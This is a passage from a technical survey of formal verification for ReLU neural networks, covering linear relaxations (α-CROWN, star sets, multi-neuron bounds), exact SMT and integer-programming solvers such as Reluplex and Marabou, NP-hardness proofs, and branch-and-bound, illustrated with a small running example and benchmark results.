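The area rule sets α one neuron at a time, which can give poor slopes for the network as a whole. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1, with x between −1 and 2, has its minimum of −0.1 at x = 0. The first neuron has u = 2 and l = −1, so the rule gives slope 1. The second has u = 1 and l = −2, so the rule gives slope 0. The resulting lower bound is x − 0.1, whose minimum is −1.1. With slope 0 for both neurons, the lower bound would be −0.1, which is exact.

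α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. As LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe it, the program starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the bound, changes every slope slightly in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, the program moves it back to the nearest end. Every slope in this range gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without affecting soundness. The search problem is not convex, however, and the program may miss the best slopes.

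The slopes in the intermediate passes can vary too. The program adjusts them only to improve the bound on the output, so it may loosen an intermediate bound. LeCates and Wu's implementation always uses the tighter of the new intermediate bound and the best one found so far.

α-CROWN does not help in the running example. The margin's lower bound uses only the upper line of h2, and that line is fixed.

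### Star sets

A star set drops the requirement of one lower line. It describes a set of points by a centre, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that the multiples of those directions must satisfy. A zonotope is the special case in which each multiple simply lies between −1 and 1. The extra inequalities allow a star set to use the full triangle around the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

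The verifier finds a neuron's lowest or highest value by solving a linear program, which means minimising or maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is much slower than back-substitution. An exact version of the method splits the set in two at every unstable neuron and can produce exponentially many pieces.

The table gives each method's lower bounds on the running example and on the function from the previous subsection. Of the five methods, all except zonotopes and CROWN give an exact bound for that function.

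| Method | Lower limit on h for an unstable neuron | Upper limit on h | Running example | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.1 on [−1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | u | 0.6 − 4ε | −0.1 |
| Zonotopes | uz/(u − l) | u(z − l)/(u − l) | 0.6 − 3ε | −0.43 |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | αz, with α set to 0 or 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) | 0.6 − 3ε | −1.1 |
| α-CROWN | αz, with α optimised | u(z − l)/(u − l) | 0.6 − 3ε | −0.1 |
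| Star sets (triangle) | the larger of 0 and z | u(z − l)/(u − l) | 0.6 − 3ε | −0.1 |

The order of precision is therefore only a rule of thumb. Intervals are usually the loosest method by far, but they can give tighter bounds than CROWN on a particular function. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the other four methods if all of them use the same bounds l and u.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

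The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) No method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set can therefore do better. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Some verifiers solve the dual of the optimisation problem instead, but they proved that for ReLU networks these verifiers have the same limit.

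The fast methods might still have fallen well short of the barrier, with room to improve. To find out, Salman and colleagues computed the best possible triangle bounds by solving a linear program for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a 1,000-node cluster and took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with a fast method based on linear bounds, an attack, and an exact solver limited to one hour per problem.

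The table shows some of their results on handwritten digits, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or whose ε-ball contains a counterexample. An attack gives a lower limit on this error, and a verifier gives an upper limit equal to 100 per cent minus the certified accuracy.

| Training | ε | Found by attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast linear bound |
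|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | at least 20.4% | 20.4% to 48.7% | at most 65.7% | at most 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | at least 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| For certifiability | 0.1 | at least 13.4% | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

In the second row, the extra computation lowers the limit by about 10 percentage points, but the limit remains far above the 34.4 per cent that the exact solver could guarantee. The barrier is thus a practical problem for networks trained in these two ways. A second experiment, on ten digits, measured the largest radius that each method could certify. For the same two kinds of training, this radius was between 1.5 and 5 times smaller than the radius at which the attack succeeded.

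The third row shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on the network. Its designers trained this one with a verifier's linear bounds as part of the objective, and the triangle comes within three percentage points of the exact answer. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier need not matter if the aim is to build networks that are easy to certify. It is still a serious limit for anyone who has to verify a network as it is.

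The bounds can be loose for three reasons. The verifier relaxes each layer over a box, so it ignores relations between neurons in the same layer. Errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer. Each unstable neuron also adds its own error, which a verifier can remove by splitting the query into cases.

### Relaxing neurons together

The barrier applies only to verifiers that bound each ReLU's output using its weighted sum alone. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still treat one neuron at a time, but they relate its output directly to all the inputs of the weighted sum, which gives a tighter set than the triangle. They report that a fast algorithm based on this set verified more images than the best possible algorithm subject to the barrier.

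A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities that each involve several neurons. The first such method, k-ReLU, takes up to k unstable neurons in a layer and encloses their inputs and outputs jointly. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, does this for many small overlapping groups and approximates the joint sets, because computing them exactly is slow.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small example of the gain. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be written as

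max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The ReLU is the same as h2 in the running example. Its input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2. Adding x2 gives (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle has lost the fact that x1 − x2 can only be large when x2 is small. A relaxation that considers x2 together with the ReLU can add the inequality

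ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

and adding x2 to both sides gives exactly 1. k-ReLU would not find this inequality, because it groups only unstable neurons and there is just one here. The choice of what to group therefore matters as much as the size of the groups.

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader and colleagues studied which functions can be computed by some ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For piecewise-linear functions of one variable, such a network exists for every convex function under DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation, and for every function, convex or not, under multi-neuron relaxations. With two variables, the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound even the maximum, whichever ReLU network computes it.

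It might seem that large enough groups would eventually make the bounds exact for every network, but Mao and colleagues proved that they do not. Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with two ReLUs:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The pairs (u1, u2) that this layer can produce form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 over these pairs. But any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A convex relaxation that treats one layer at a time cannot exclude this point later, so its lower bound is at most 0 even if it treats all the neurons in each layer jointly. Scaling the output weights can make the error arbitrarily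 large.

Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general either. If a method relaxes only a fixed fraction of the layers at once, one can insert identity layers, which just copy their input, between the two halves of the network until no group spans both. Mao and colleagues call this a "universal convex barrier". They have revised the paper since 2024 and formalised all the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

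For every ReLU network and every convex input region with flat sides, there is another network that computes the same function and that a strong multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. This result is only of theoretical interest, because constructing that network uses the exact bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The strong relaxation has a more practical advantage when the verifier splits the input region into cases. In the worst case it needs no more cases than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Each case takes longer, however, so the verifier is not guaranteed to be faster overall.

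Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, write joint inequalities for a small number of neurons and keep single-neuron bounds for the rest. They select the neurons using rules that case-splitting verifiers already have for finding those whose relaxation loses the most precision. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on local robustness queries for fully connected networks that recognise digits. It solved 49 per cent more queries than Marabou without it and reduced the running time by 17 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but they come from one kind of small network and compare the method only with others inside Marabou.

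### Lipschitz and semidefinite bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the margin changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, a margin of m at the centre guarantees the label for every ε below m/L. The simple way to find L is to multiply the largest possible growth in each layer. In the running example, a move of ε in each coordinate changes each weighted sum by at most 2ε, and the margin combines two ReLUs, so L = 4. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − 4ε, the same bound that intervals give. Such products become very loose in deep networks. Better methods estimate a constant that holds only in the region under study, where many neurons are stable.

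Semidefinite relaxations are among the methods that need the most computation. They replace each ReLU with the quadratic conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, which force h to be either 0 or z. The verifier puts the number 1, the inputs and all the neurons into one vector and forms the matrix of all pairwise products of its entries. The conditions are linear in this matrix. The only difficult requirement is that the matrix must come from a single vector. The relaxation weakens this to positive semidefiniteness, a convex condition that every such matrix satisfies. Because the matrix contains a product for every pair of neurons, the method can keep relations between neurons that the triangle relaxation loses.

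The matrix has one row for every neuron, which restricts the method to small networks. For the 53,000-neuron networks of Gehr and colleagues, it would have about 2.8 billion entries. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) tried to certify digit classifiers against an attacker who changes one small patch of the image at an unknown position. Their networks had at most three hidden layers of 100 neurons. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on adversarial examples, their method verified 91 of 100 test images and CROWN verified 47. On the larger network with ordinary training, CROWN verified 84 and their method verified 69. These results reflect more than the difference in relaxations, because CROWN had to work with a region in which the whole image can change.

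### Speed and memory

Current verifiers rely mostly on α-CROWN. Its standard implementation is the Python library auto_LiRPA, and the two best tools in the 2024 and 2025 competitions are built on it. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, a C++ implementation, partly so that verifiers written in other languages can use α-CROWN without starting Python. They compared the two programs on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, with the same number of optimisation steps and a limit of 300 seconds.

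On ordinary processors, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 queries and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. Most of the difference came from the CIFAR-100 image networks, which have up to 3.8 million parameters. Luna finished 170 of the 200 queries on these networks and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On the queries that both finished, Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 137. With a graphics processor (GPU), both programs finished every query, and Luna was between 1.5 and 3.8 times as fast, depending on the benchmark. The two programs' bounds were nearly the same. They differed most clearly on the taxiing benchmark LinearizeNN, where Luna's were about 10 per cent narrower.

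"Finished" here means that the program returned bounds, even if they were too loose to prove the property. Some of Luna's speed advantage comes from a shorter start-up time. On the tiny text classifiers of safeNLP, Luna took 0.5 seconds on a CPU and auto_LiRPA took 5.1 seconds, and both were slower with a GPU. For long runs on large networks, the better guide is probably the CIFAR-100 result with a GPU, where Luna was about twice as fast.

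Memory can be a tighter limit than time. Back-substitution stores a matrix of coefficients for each layer it passes through, in addition to the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this memory between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models. In the first, each GPU holds half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients. This cut peak memory on a very wide network with one hidden layer from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, the program computes some intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic. With two hidden-layer pairs, the output bounds moved by up to about 6. With three pairs they moved by almost 800, which left them sound but too loose to be useful.

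In the second approach, each GPU stores half of the weights, and the program assembles each full matrix only while using it. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on networks with layers of 4,096 neurons or more.

This saving disappears when the verifier also splits cases, because α-CROWN then stores a separate set of slopes for every open case. For one digit network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, and distributing the weights made no useful difference. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future versions need to distribute the slopes. They tested only two GPUs, so it is not known how either approach behaves with more.

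## Deciding the question exactly with SAT, SMT and integer programming

In the running example with ε = 0.35, linear bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.45, which leaves the answer unknown. Exact methods can settle such a query because they give a solver constraints that describe the network exactly, not a relaxation of it.

### The network as constraints

At ε = 0.35 both inputs lie between 0.15 and 0.85. Writing z1 and z2 for the inputs of the two ReLUs, a counterexample has to satisfy

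0.15 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.85
0.15 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.85
z1 = x1 + x2
z2 = x1 − x2
h1 = ReLU(z1)
h2 = ReLU(z2)
h1 − h2 − 0.4 ≤ 0

Without the two ReLU lines, this would be an ordinary linear program. The line for h1 simplifies to h1 = z1, because z1 lies between 0.3 and 1.7. But z2 lies between −0.7 and 0.7, so the line for h2 requires a choice between two cases: either z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0, or z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2. A network with n unstable neurons has n such choices, and exact solvers differ mainly in how they represent these choices and how long they delay making them.

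### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, the constraints are

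h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

For the second neuron of the running example, they become

h2 ≥ 0
h2 ≥ x1 − x2
h2 ≤ 0.7a
h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.7(1 − a)

With a = 0, the third line forces h2 to be 0, and the second then requires x1 ≤ x2. The margin is x1 + x2 − 0.4, which has a minimum of −0.1 at (0.15, 0.15). With a = 1, the second and fourth lines force h2 to equal x1 − x2. The margin is then 2x2 − 0.4, which has the same minimum along the whole bottom edge of the square. The answer is SAT. At the counterexample (0.15, 0.15), the network gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.4.

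For other values of ε up to 0.5, both cases give a minimum of 0.6 − 2ε. The label therefore holds for every ε below 0.3, whereas intervals could certify it only below 0.15 and linear bounds only below 0.20.

A MILP solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four inequalities into the triangle relaxation. In the example, a = 0.5 allows h2 = 0.35 at (0.15, 0.15), which gives −0.45 again. The solver then fixes a at 0 and at 1 and solves a linear program for each. With many neurons, it saves time by abandoning any branch in which the relaxation rules out a counterexample.

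Tight values of l and u shrink the triangle and show that more neurons are stable. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for neurons whose state is still unclear. They tested how much such details affect verification time by removing them one at a time on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Skipping the interval step raised this to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds for all possible images instead of the ε-ball raised it to 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. Several earlier MILP verifiers had replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. This change alone raised the average to 4,598 seconds.

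The method determined, for every test image, whether this classifier was robust at ε = 0.1. Exactly 4.38 per cent of the images were misclassified or had a counterexample in the ball. A strong attack had found 4.11 per cent, and the best earlier verifier could guarantee only that the figure was at most 5.82 per cent. The attack was much less reliable at large radii. On a network trained for ε = 0.4, it found 39.2 per cent, while the exact figure was 49.0 per cent.

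Tjeng and colleagues also ran the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, and it reached the 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of images. However, the network misclassified 73 per cent of the images before they were altered, and these required no search.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines two programs. A SAT engine, which handles only true-or-false variables, represents each inequality as one of these variables and chooses which to make true. A theory solver then checks whether the chosen inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, the SAT engine rules out that combination and tries another.

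An engineer can give a ReLU network to any SMT solver for linear arithmetic by writing each ReLU as an "or" between its two cases. With n ReLUs, the SAT engine may then have to check a large share of the 2^n combinations. Katz and colleagues tried four general SMT solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each. Two of the solvers answered none of the queries, and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, answered three within about a second and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

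Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, chosen so that all the equations hold, and keeps adjusting the values that lie outside their bounds. Reluplex treats z and h of each neuron as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU between them. It then works as follows:

1. If a variable is outside its bounds, correct it with simplex steps.
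2. If all the bounds hold but some neuron has h ≠ ReLU(z), change z or h so that they match, and return to step 1.
3. If the same neuron has needed five corrections, split the query into a case with z ≤ 0 and a case with z ≥ 0.
4. Stop with SAT when all the bounds and all the ReLUs hold, or with UNSAT when every case has led to a contradiction.

In the running example with ε = 0.35, Reluplex starts with all variables at 0. The inputs are below their lower bound, so it raises both to 0.15, which makes z1 = 0.3 and z2 = 0. Since h1 and h2 are still 0, the margin is −0.4 and every linear constraint holds. But h1 should equal ReLU(z1), which is 0.3. Correcting it raises the margin to −0.1, which is still not positive, so the linear and ReLU constraints now all hold. Reluplex has found the counterexample (0.15, 0.15) without splitting.

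At ε = 0.25 there is no counterexample, and repairing one violation keeps creating another. Both inputs start at 0.25, which makes h1 0.5 and the margin 0.1, above the required maximum of 0. The program raises h2 to 0.1 to lower the margin, but z2 is still 0, so it raises x1 to 0.35 to make them match. This raises z1, and therefore h1, to 0.6. The margin is then 0.1 again, and h2 has to rise further. After a few rounds the program splits on the second neuron. Whether that neuron is active or inactive, the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the square, so the answer is UNSAT.

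Reluplex also tightens the bounds on variables during the search. On ACAS Xu, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it looks for the split that caused it. If the search is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, Reluplex can undo the last three at once. It uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors prevent a strict guarantee of soundness.

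### ACAS Xu, then and now

In the main experiment, Reluplex checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on a single network and some on most of the 45. The times below are totals over the networks on which it reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Time (hours) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 | 372,903 |
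| 3 | 42 proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | 1 timed out | – | – |
| 8 | 1 counterexample | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The 166 decided queries took about ten days of computing. On property 3, Reluplex needed an average of 1,240 splits per network, compared with about 10^90 combinations of neuron states. The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy.

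In a smaller experiment on local robustness, proof time rose steeply with the size of the region. For one network and one input, Reluplex proved robustness at a radius of 0.01 in 6 seconds, at 0.05 in 22 minutes, and at 0.1 in four hours.

Today's tools work under much tighter time limits. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition rules, which cap the combined time limits for all queries in a benchmark at six hours. This allows an average of 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, whereas Reluplex averaged nearly an hour and a half on the queries it decided. The 116 seconds is a limit, not a measured solving time, and hardware accounts for part of the change because competitors may use a machine with 64 virtual processors or a GPU.

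The leading tools still use exact encodings. α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP verification competition in 2025, uses integer programming on smaller networks and takes the bounds l and u from α-CROWN. NeuralSAT, the runner-up, still divides the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver, as in SMT.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine. It initially supported only ReLU and maximum functions and made little use of the network's layered structure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a program so changed that the Reluplex procedure is no longer the default.

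The new default, DeepSoI, replaces the neuron-by-neuron repairs. It adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints and searches for values that reduce the total, using a convex solver and some random choices. A total of zero means all the ReLU constraints hold. Because the total includes every neuron's violation, it reveals when repairing one neuron undoes the repair of another, as happened in the running example at ε = 0.25. When the search fails, Marabou splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

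Marabou 2.0 also runs a DeepPoly/CROWN analysis every time the search reaches a new state, and passes the tighter bounds to the solver. It now performs each split by changing a variable's bounds instead of adding equations. According to Wu and colleagues, this change alone cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. The parallel version divides up the input region for networks with at most ten inputs, such as ACAS Xu, and splits on neurons for networks with more inputs. The program can now also record proofs of its UNSAT answers.

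Another option passes the whole query to Gurobi as an integer program, because Gurobi and Marabou's own solver tend to do well on different queries. This may help reconcile two early results that seem to conflict. Gurobi did badly in the Reluplex experiment, yet Tjeng and colleagues report that their integer programs found the nearest counterexample to a digit 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The exact ratio is uncertain because they took Reluplex's times from another paper. Their encoding also used much more careful bounds, and their queries concerned regions close to a single image, where most neurons are stable.

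Marabou accepts hand-written constraints, so it can handle systems that do not fit the usual network format. One example is Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a shared computing cluster. Marabou checked whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. It proved that they could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and found violations for some.

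### Networks as Boolean formulas

A solver can check a binarised neural network without using real numbers. In these networks, all neuron outputs and nearly all weights are −1 or 1, which saves memory on phones and embedded devices. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated such networks exactly into Boolean formulas for a SAT solver.

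A neuron from one of their examples has two inputs. After its weighted sum and a normalisation step, it returns 1 if

0.06(x1 − x2 − 0.4) + 0.1 ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. The condition simplifies to x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27. Since each input is −1 or 1, the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, and the condition fails only when x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. If 1 stands for "true", the neuron computes "x1 or not x2", and the decimals have disappeared.

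A neuron with many inputs becomes a statement of the form "at least k of these literals are true", where a literal is a variable or its negation. To express this without arithmetic, the encoding keeps a running count. A new variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true:

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (literal i and r(i − 1, j − 1))

The count needs roughly k extra variables per input, so the formulas become large. Narodytska and colleagues therefore also tried solving them in stages. The solver picks a possible output of the first block of layers and checks whether the remaining layers can turn it into a wrong label. If they can't, the solver derives a formula that excludes this output and others that fail for the same reason, then tries again.

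On 200 robustness queries about handwritten digits, where each pixel value could change by at most 1, the SAT solver decided 180 when given the full formula and 171 when it searched in stages. An integer programming encoding decided 130. On rotated digits, the staged search decided 197 queries, the full formula 179 and integer programming 125. The approach relies on binary weights and does not work for ordinary ReLU networks.

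### Formulas as networks

Researchers prove that verification is hard by translating in the other direction, from 3-SAT to verification. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause has three literals, as in "p or q or not r". It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

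Katz and colleagues use one network input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute each clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − (sum of the three literals))

A clause has value 1 if at least one of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. A formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when its clause values can sum to m.

The difficulty is that a property can confine an input to the range from 0 to 1 but cannot restrict it to the two end points. If every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause has the value 1 and every formula looks satisfiable. To exclude such inputs, the proof adds the function

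ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for each input x, where ε is now just a very small number, and requires its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this requirement excludes nothing, because the function is 0 at x = 0.5. The repair is simple. If the value has to equal ε, only x = 0 and x = 1 remain.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a construction that needs no such restriction. For an input x that stands for the variable p, the two literals are

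p: 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)
not p: 2 ReLU(0.5 − x) − 2 ReLU(−x)

The value of p rises from 0 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 1, and the value of "not p" falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5. They are never both positive. If s is the sum of the literals' values in a clause, the clause has the value ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1. For example, the clause "p or q or not r" has the value 1 at (1, 0, 1) and 0 at both (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

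Allowing fractional inputs does not raise the network's maximum output. If a clause is false after each input is rounded to 0 or 1, all its literals were already 0 before rounding, so the output on the original input never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. For n variables and m clauses, the network has only 4n + 2m + 1 neurons beyond its inputs, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach m could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

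NP-completeness also requires that counterexamples be easy to check. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that running the network on a counterexample may not be an easy check, because the counterexample consists of real numbers, which could take unlimited space to write down. A safer certificate is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given this list, the network is linear, and solving a linear program quickly finds a counterexample or shows that the list allows none. The same paper proves that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and simple properties. A revised version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

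Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Deciding whether the property holds is the complementary problem, which is in co-NP. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false, but some true properties probably have no equally short proof.

### What hardness predicts for trained networks

The proofs show that, unless P = NP, every exact verifier will be slow on some networks, but not that these include networks trained to recognise digits. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of neurons did not predict the difficulty well for digit classifiers at ε = 0.1.

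| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Time per image (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, with linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, with linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

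The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify. The slowest network in the table has only 500 ReLUs. Much of the variation in time comes from the number of unstable neurons and the number of rival labels that the bounds can eliminate in advance. Training a network for one kind of verifier does not necessarily help another. On the last network, the semidefinite method certified 372 images for which the integer program ran out of time.

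More recent results also depend on the network and the radius. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on fully connected digit classifiers with ordinary training. It timed out on 4 of 993 images with two layers of 256 neurons and ε = 0.03, and on 231 of 840 with six layers and ε = 0.05.

On three CIFAR-10 networks with two to thirteen times as many neurons as these digit classifiers, it timed out on only about 6 per cent of images. Nearly all the decided queries had counterexamples, which are often quick to find, so the low timeout rate does not show that the larger networks were easy to verify. On the smallest of the three, Afzal and colleagues report 615 counterexamples, 14 proofs and 38 timeouts, so more than two thirds of the queries without a known counterexample remained undecided.

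Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, even if random noise perturbs every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average unless a widely believed conjecture about randomised algorithms is false. If the conjecture holds, the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights. Trained networks are not noisy versions of 3-SAT formulas, though, so how hard they are to verify remains a question for experiments.

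### Other security questions

In a paper dated 25 September 2026, Wurm shows that several security properties other than robustness are equally hard to decide. Monotonicity, non-interference (the output reveals nothing about a private part of the input) and counterfactual fairness are all co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. So is resistance to inversion, in which an attacker tries to recover an input from the output. Existing verifiers for output ranges or for the equivalence of two networks can decide the first three without modification.

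Detecting backdoors is harder than verifying robustness. An attacker who tampers with the training data can teach a network to misbehave whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether there exists a trigger that works for all inputs in a set. Robustness involves only "for all", and adding "there exists" moves the problem one level up in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. Wurm proves this for triggers built from a finite set of values. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no method can reduce backdoor detection to a reasonable number of robustness queries. This result, too, concerns the worst case, and particular backdoors may be easy to find.

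The largest increase in difficulty comes when the weights can change, for instance because radiation or an attacker flips bits in memory. In the running example, the first neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2). If the weight of x1 were an unknown w, the sum would be w·x1 + x2, which contains a product of two unknowns. Deciding whether such faults can cause a violation is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm shows that this remains true even when each weight can vary only within a very small range, and for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. The integer and SMT encodings treat every weight as a constant, so they cannot express this query.

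## Combining bounds with case splitting, and how far it scales

Linear bounds are fast but leave many true properties undecided. Exact solvers can settle those properties but may have to check a huge number of cases. Branch and bound combines the two methods by computing a fast bound first, splitting the query only if that bound fails, and then bounding each part. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions work this way and compute their linear bounds on GPUs.

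An integer programming solver also alternates between bounding and splitting, but it solves a linear program for every case. Back-substitution gives looser bounds than a linear program, but a GPU can compute them for many cases at once.

### Bound, split, bound again

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
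2. If the bound is positive, discard the case, because it contains no counterexample.
3. If not, run the network on a promising point, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the real margin there is zero or negative, stop with SAT.
4. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.
5. Stop with UNSAT when the list is empty.

In the running example at ε = 0.25, linear bounds show only that the margin is at least −0.15, which leaves the answer unknown. The verifier then splits on h2, the only unstable neuron. If h2 is off, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.4, and if it is on, the margin is 2x2 − 0.4. Both inputs are at least 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.1 in both cases and the answer is UNSAT. This one split raises the limit on ε that linear bounds can certify from 0.20 to 0.30, which is the exact value.

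The verifier could split the input region instead of the neuron. The table shows the results of halving one side of the box at a time and recomputing the linear bound.

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.15 | split x1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.017 | proved |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.067 | split x2 |
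| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.35 | proved |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.025 | split x1 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.017 | proved |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.058 | proved |

Input splitting takes three splits instead of one, because smaller boxes reduce the overestimate of h2 only gradually. It is still the better choice for many networks with few inputs. Halving every side of an ACAS Xu region gives 32 boxes, however many neurons the network has, while doing the same to a CIFAR-10 region would give 2^3072. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does both at once.

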